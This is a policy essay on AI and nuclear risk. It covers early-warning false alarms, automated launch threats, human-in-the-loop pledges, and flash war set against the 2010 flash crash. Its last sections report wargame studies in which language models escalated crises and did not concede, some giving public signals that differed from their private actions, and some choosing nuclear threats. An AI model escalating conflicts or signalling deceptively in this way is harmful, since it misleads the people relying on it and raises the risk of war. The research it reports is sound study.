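Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case for using AI in early warning. AI can process far more data in a few minutes than people can, so it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Missing fewer attacks would make a surprise first strike less likely to succeed.

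The Suez reports of November 1956 suggest how this might work. Somebody knew about the scheduled Soviet exercise and the Syrian president's escort, but the people in Washington who were adding up the reports did not have that information. A system that could search exercise schedules and flight plans in seconds might have explained two of the four alarming reports before anyone treated the four as a pattern.

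The risk model of Barrett and colleagues gives a rough idea of what quicker checking would be worth. The table applies it to false alarms of a submarine attack during a crisis, and gives the share that would still be unresolved when American leaders had to decide:

| Change | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Operators resolve alarms in half the time | 16% |
| Leaders have half as long to decide | 63% |
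| Both | 40% |

So AI loosens the coupling only if leaders use the time it saves to deliberate. One reason to expect them to is that a missile's flight time sets the final deadline. But some workshop participants feared that AI analyses would encourage quicker decisions and raise the tempo of a conflict. Blair's account of presidents under pressure to approve retaliation at once also suggests that leaders might decide sooner.

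Keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coast, or scrapping the silo missiles as Blair wanted, would relieve the time pressure without AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any proposed use of AI with changes in doctrine or simpler technology that might achieve as much at lower risk. The workshop's participants were least worried about AI whose output people could check without time pressure, which describes maintenance and logistics far better than missile warning in a crisis.

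### AI outside the command system

Shanahan accepts that a machine with authority to launch would be the gravest danger, but he thinks governments understand that risk and could rule it out fairly easily. He is more concerned about AI in conventional systems. A decision to use nuclear weapons follows a long process that draws on ordinary intelligence, surveillance and planning, and AI is spreading through all of these. An error in an image classifier or a language model's summary could pass from one system to another and reach the president as an established fact, and the officials giving the briefing might not know that AI was involved.

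In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan said that rapid progress in AI over the past year had made these risks worse, including those from AI that takes actions on people's behalf, which he had warned about in 2025. His proposals are mostly about finding out how AI is being used. He wants the armed forces to map where AI is used in anything that feeds into nuclear decisions, and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

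The Pentagon is adopting AI in the areas Shanahan has in mind, which supports his argument. Scharre and Depp say that it is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran. But Shanahan's argument is hard to test. He cites no case in which AI in a conventional system distorted a nuclear decision, and such a case might leave little trace if leaders did not know that AI had influenced them. The nearest precedent is the night of the Suez reports, when people, without any help from a computer, briefly mistook ordinary military intelligence for the start of a general war.

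Bracken extended his argument to AI in 2019 and 2020, and he too considered systems outside NC3. He argued that AI that finds and tracks mobile missiles threatens a rival's deterrent and pushes the rival towards quicker release of its weapons. A country puts missiles on trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. If it believes the enemy can follow the trucks, it has reason to disperse them earlier in a crisis, let local commanders fire, or launch on warning. Shanahan describes the same danger for submarines.

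This is the mutual coupling Bracken described in 1983, with a new cause. When one side improves its surveillance, the other shortens its launch procedures, and neither has to put AI into its own command system. The remedy Podvig found in the Soviet case would not help much here, because a reserve command post like Perimeter's can preserve the order to retaliate but cannot protect the missiles needed to carry it out. The argument depends on how well the tracking works, or at least on how well the rival thinks it works, and a rival that cannot tell may assume that it works well.

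### Automating a threat on purpose

These dangers are side effects, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a government might also tighten the coupling deliberately. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect.

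In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated American system for retaliating after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that an aggressor would use such a system to keep other countries out of a war. To test the idea, they gave British respondents a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents then read a second version with an explicit nuclear threat. In one form of this version Putin keeps control of the launch decision, and in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one form, and members of parliament read both.

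| Sample | Was the automated threat more credible? | Were people less willing to defy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, milder wording | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference: 39.1% against 38.5% | Yes, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale |

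The percentages for credibility are respondents' average estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat. In their 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That fairly describes the first public sample, but the members of parliament, who are closest to real decisions, did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, though they were still a little less willing to defy it. The 2025 paper suggests that they may have been less sure of their estimates or thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

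The scenario also gave respondents a certainty that governments would lack, because in it British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Schelling's trick of throwing the steering wheel out of the car works only if the other driver sees it happen, and nobody can see from outside whether a launch program has a hidden override. Explicit threats also had drawbacks. In the first public sample, they raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament.

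The main objection is that automation would remove the human checks that caught earlier false warnings. The machine in the scenario would launch on any report of NATO aircraft or missiles, even a false one like the 1956 report of aircraft that turned out to be swans. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system. Schwartz and Horowitz do not dispute these risks. They call automated launch incredibly dangerous, say their results are no reason to adopt it, and suggest international agreements to limit it. They argue that a reckless leader might see the danger as an advantage.

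### What the human-in-the-loop rule covers

Nuclear-armed states have mostly answered these worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all affirmed human control in some form. India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

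The promises cover different parts of the chain. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which on a natural reading includes warning and assessment. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the last step. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign a broader non-binding declaration at a summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

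American law is also fairly narrow. Under Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This covers the steps after the president has decided, but not the information he decides on. In May 2026 the Trump administration used the broader wording, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists found that there was no known American guidance for judging which uses of AI in NC3 would be acceptable.

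Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described covers much more than nuclear weapons, but he described it in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

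*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish arms control institute SIPRI, finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". Russia has opposed putting the second term into international agreements because international law does not define it.

Even a precise and binding rule would leave most of the coupling in place. People were in the loop throughout the systems that Bracken and Blair described. Officers assessed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, and in Blair's timetable a president still decides, in six minutes or less. The rule would be valuable because it would forbid the machine in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, which would remove the last point at which someone could stop a false warning. But it would not give the president more time, keep the sensors independent, or ensure that he knows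 where his information came from.

The promises about "informing" decisions could cover more if governments defined the term. They might require, for example, that warning crews can always see each sensor's data without the model's interpretation. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would deal with Blair's problem directly.

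In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement may affect the coupling between rivals. In 1978 Washington had to signal its concern about two Soviet submarines by dispersing its bombers. A working channel would let each side ask about a strange movement before reacting, as long as someone answered before a missile could arrive.

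## Flash war: when opposing automated systems react to each other

People carried out each step in the loop of mutual alerts that Bracken described, and in the submarine episode of 1978 they had time to think. A flash war would be a similar loop with software in place of the people. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed drones that are allowed to return fire without human approval. If one drone fired by mistake, the other side's drones would fire back, and dozens of exchanges could follow before an officer on either side understood what was happening.

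### Scharre's comparison and its use in AI safety

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compared this danger to a stock market crash. Faster reactions win battles, so armed forces have a reason to automate. Chinese military writers had already speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. In a later interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions are bad but faster.

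Scharre expects this to take decades. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defences that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, but crews have seldom used the automatic modes in war. Even so, there were accidents, including some in 2003 when American Patriot missile batteries fired on their own side.

AI safety researchers soon took up the argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that if several countries adopted automatic retaliation, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before anyone intervened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the comparison with markets and describes the danger as especially severe where AI is connected to nuclear arsenals.

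*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats flash war as one case of the wider problem of feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another. Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, but errors that are tolerable in one system can compound when many interact. Making each system do what its owner wants does not solve this, because the owners may want incompatible things. For example, both fleets in the strait could follow their governments' instructions exactly and still start a war.

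### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed this "flash crash" in findings released that September, which are part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

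At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The company had made its last sale this large partly by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

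High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold little for long, were probably among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts, but they traded nearly 140,000, more than a third of the total volume. Nearly all of those purchases and sales cancelled out, so they added volume but absorbed little of the selling. The selling program was tied to volume, so it sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a post on the economist Donald Marron's blog, identifies this loop as the cause of the crash. The E-mini fell about 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

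By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until the exchange reopened the market with an auction. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the fall.

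The five-second pause gave buyers a chance to come back, but it did not stop the seller. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the next few minutes, while prices were rising. The pause also covered only one market. Many firms that normally traded individual shares had paused their own trading, and because they withdrew at the same time, almost nobody was left to buy. Extracts from the official report published by TraderPlanet (2010) describe trades at a penny and at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled trades more than 60 per cent away from a reference price.

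In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the fall as on ordinary days. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order of 75,000. The programs' speed made the fall quick, but it would not have been so deep without a very large order and a badly chosen selling rule.

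Scharre's main point is that an exchange could end the crash by halting trading for everyone, a measure regulators have relied on since, but nobody can call a time-out in war. According to *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), the consequences are likely to be worse in a conflict than in finance, because no overarching authority could enforce a failsafe. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled trades after the crash. Low prices also attract buyers, whereas a lull in fighting may only give both sides time to reload.

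### Speed and growth

An exchange can be fast without escalating. If each reaction in a hypothetical exchange is a fixed multiple, r, of the one before, then after n exchanges the response is rⁿ times its original size, which grows only if r is greater than 1.

| Each reaction compared with the last | Exchanges | Time taken | Final response compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4 | One day | About 2 times |
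| 1.2 times | 30 | Five minutes | About 237 times |
| 0.8 times | 30 | Five minutes | About 0.001 times |

At four exchanges a day, thirty exchanges would take about a week. The response would still grow 237-fold, but people would have six hours after each exchange to stop. In the five-minute case, an officer who needs two minutes to notice the fighting and switch the system off would do so only after twelve exchanges, when the response had already grown ninefold. Speed takes away the chance to intervene, but the response escalates only if each reaction is larger than the one before. In the last row, where reactions shrink, the exchange dies out however fast it runs.

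Reactions can grow even if neither side intends to escalate. If each side tries to match what it received but overestimates it by 20 per cent, each response is 1.2 times the last (r = 1.2). Overestimates are likely because, as Bracken noted, wrongly ignoring a threat could be disastrous. Restraint by one side can be enough to offset this, because the two sides' multiples are multiplied together. If one side answers with 1.5 times what it received and the other with 0.6 times, each round trip multiplies the response by 0.9, and the clash fades.

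Real forces run out of weapons, and r may change as the fighting grows. Such a change is roughly what Bracken meant by a threshold above which precautions stop calming the other side. No public study has measured r, the central quantity in the flash war argument, for any pair of opposing military systems.

### What language models choose in simulated crises

Researchers have tested whether AI models tend to escalate conflicts in several experiments. In January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

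In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both players moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was unintended.

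No model made a concession or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models' nuclear escalation. Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against the other models without a time limit and 75 per cent with one.

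These results suggest that the models escalate in response to each other, but the game may have encouraged this. Every game ended with a winner, so a model had little to gain by conceding, whereas a real government might welcome a draw.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country being advised and the wording. They put each version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios a model chose among five options:

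- no escalation
- a conventional threat
- conventional force
- a nuclear threat
- nuclear use

The Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Almost all of these choices were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

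Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which looks far more cautious in the second. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. In one study the model gave advice on a single decision, and in the other it played a long contest against an opponent who might be bluffing.

The models' answers also often changed when a question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that tested such a model once would learn little about how it would react the next time. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent or more restrained.

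These experiments all test what models choose, not how fast coupled systems escalate out of control. Payne's players waited for each other, and the benchmark had no opponent. The systems that might exchange fire within seconds are also a different kind of software. Today's automatic air defences do not use a language model to decide when to fire. The experiments are more relevant to AI that advises commanders, which could make each reaction larger even if people still decided when to react.

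### Objections from history and from drones

No flash war is known to have happened, though automated defences have existed for some forty years. But crews seldom switched these defences to automatic, and the defences rarely faced an opposing system that was also automatic. Scharre says that even in Ukraine, where both sides use drones in huge numbers, people control most of them remotely. The lack of a flash war is therefore reassuring about how armed forces have used automation so far, but it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if two autonomous fleets met.

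A second objection is that drones in a strait cannot start a major war alone, because political leaders have to decide to widen the fighting. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, writes more generally in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that technology affects a conflict through the choices of decision-makers. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy said the United States should attack the missile sites in Cuba if they fired on more planes, but he did not attack that day.

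This objection is strong for nuclear weapons, since most nuclear powers have promised to keep the decision to use them in human hands. It is weaker for the fighting that comes before. Kennedy had to respond to the loss of one aircraft. A leader who learned of a clash after thirty exchanges might have lost a fleet, with no clear account of who fired first. Leaders might also make the political decision too early, before they know what situation it will apply to, as with predelegation. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders try to look tough in negotiations by writing "red lines" directly into their drones' instructions.

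The best evidence against the flash war argument comes from Lin-Greenberg's own wargames. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a plane with a crew of four, all killed, for the other three. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes.

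Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, all three would be in the crewed group only one time in 35. A survey of 158 American officers found a difference in the same direction, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. Russia's responses to two shootdowns in 2015 also fit this pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

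In terms of the earlier example, people who lose a machine tend to keep r below one. But in the wargames they did so by discussing reputation, proportion and the enemy's next move for half an hour, and a flash war would leave no time for that. Software would show the same restraint only if somebody had programmed it to. The wargames also involved only one unarmed aircraft and no reply from the other side, and Lin-Greenberg expects people to lose patience if the losses continue.

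Incidents may also become more common when losing a drone matters little. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation. He describes both this moral hazard and the calming effect in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), a report on one of his talks. If drones halve the chance that an incident escalates but triple the number of incidents, the overall risk rises by half. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) also allows that autonomous systems could either shorten the path from an accident to escalation or help countries buy time.

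### Brakes without a referee

Governments can limit their own weapons without an outside authority. The simplest limit would let a system shoot down an incoming missile automatically but require a person to approve any strike in return. This would loosen the link between a country's sensors and its attacking forces while giving up little protection, because the defences would still work at full speed. The rule would have to treat crewed aircraft differently from missiles, because the other side would see a ship automatically firing on a crewed aircraft as more than self-defence.

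A military circuit breaker would go further and stop all automatic fire after a set number of exchanges. With r at 1.2, a halt after five exchanges would hold the response to about 2.5 times its original size. But an enemy might keep shooting during the pause. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but says he does not know how to make one work in practice. Rivals would also struggle to verify such a limit.

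Testing might show in advance whether automated systems would escalate in response to each other. Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating AI systems together as well as individually. An armed force can test its drones against copies of themselves or against a guess at the enemy's drones, but it will not have the enemy's actual software.

Hotlines can help at a later stage, after a clash but before political leaders decide to widen it. In Payne's game, only one player knew that an escalation was accidental. A call would let that player tell the other, who might or might not believe it. But a call takes minutes to arrange, so the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 would help in a fast clash only if something else had already stopped the shooting.

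Scharre and Michael Horowitz have proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, which would make the first link in the chain, a chance encounter, less likely to set off the reactions that follow. It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other, banned simulated attacks and arranged regular meetings to review what had gone wrong. A version for uncrewed systems could set minimum distances and agree on signals that a drone must give and recognise. The review meetings might be as useful as the rules, because they would give both governments some evidence of how their machines react to each other.
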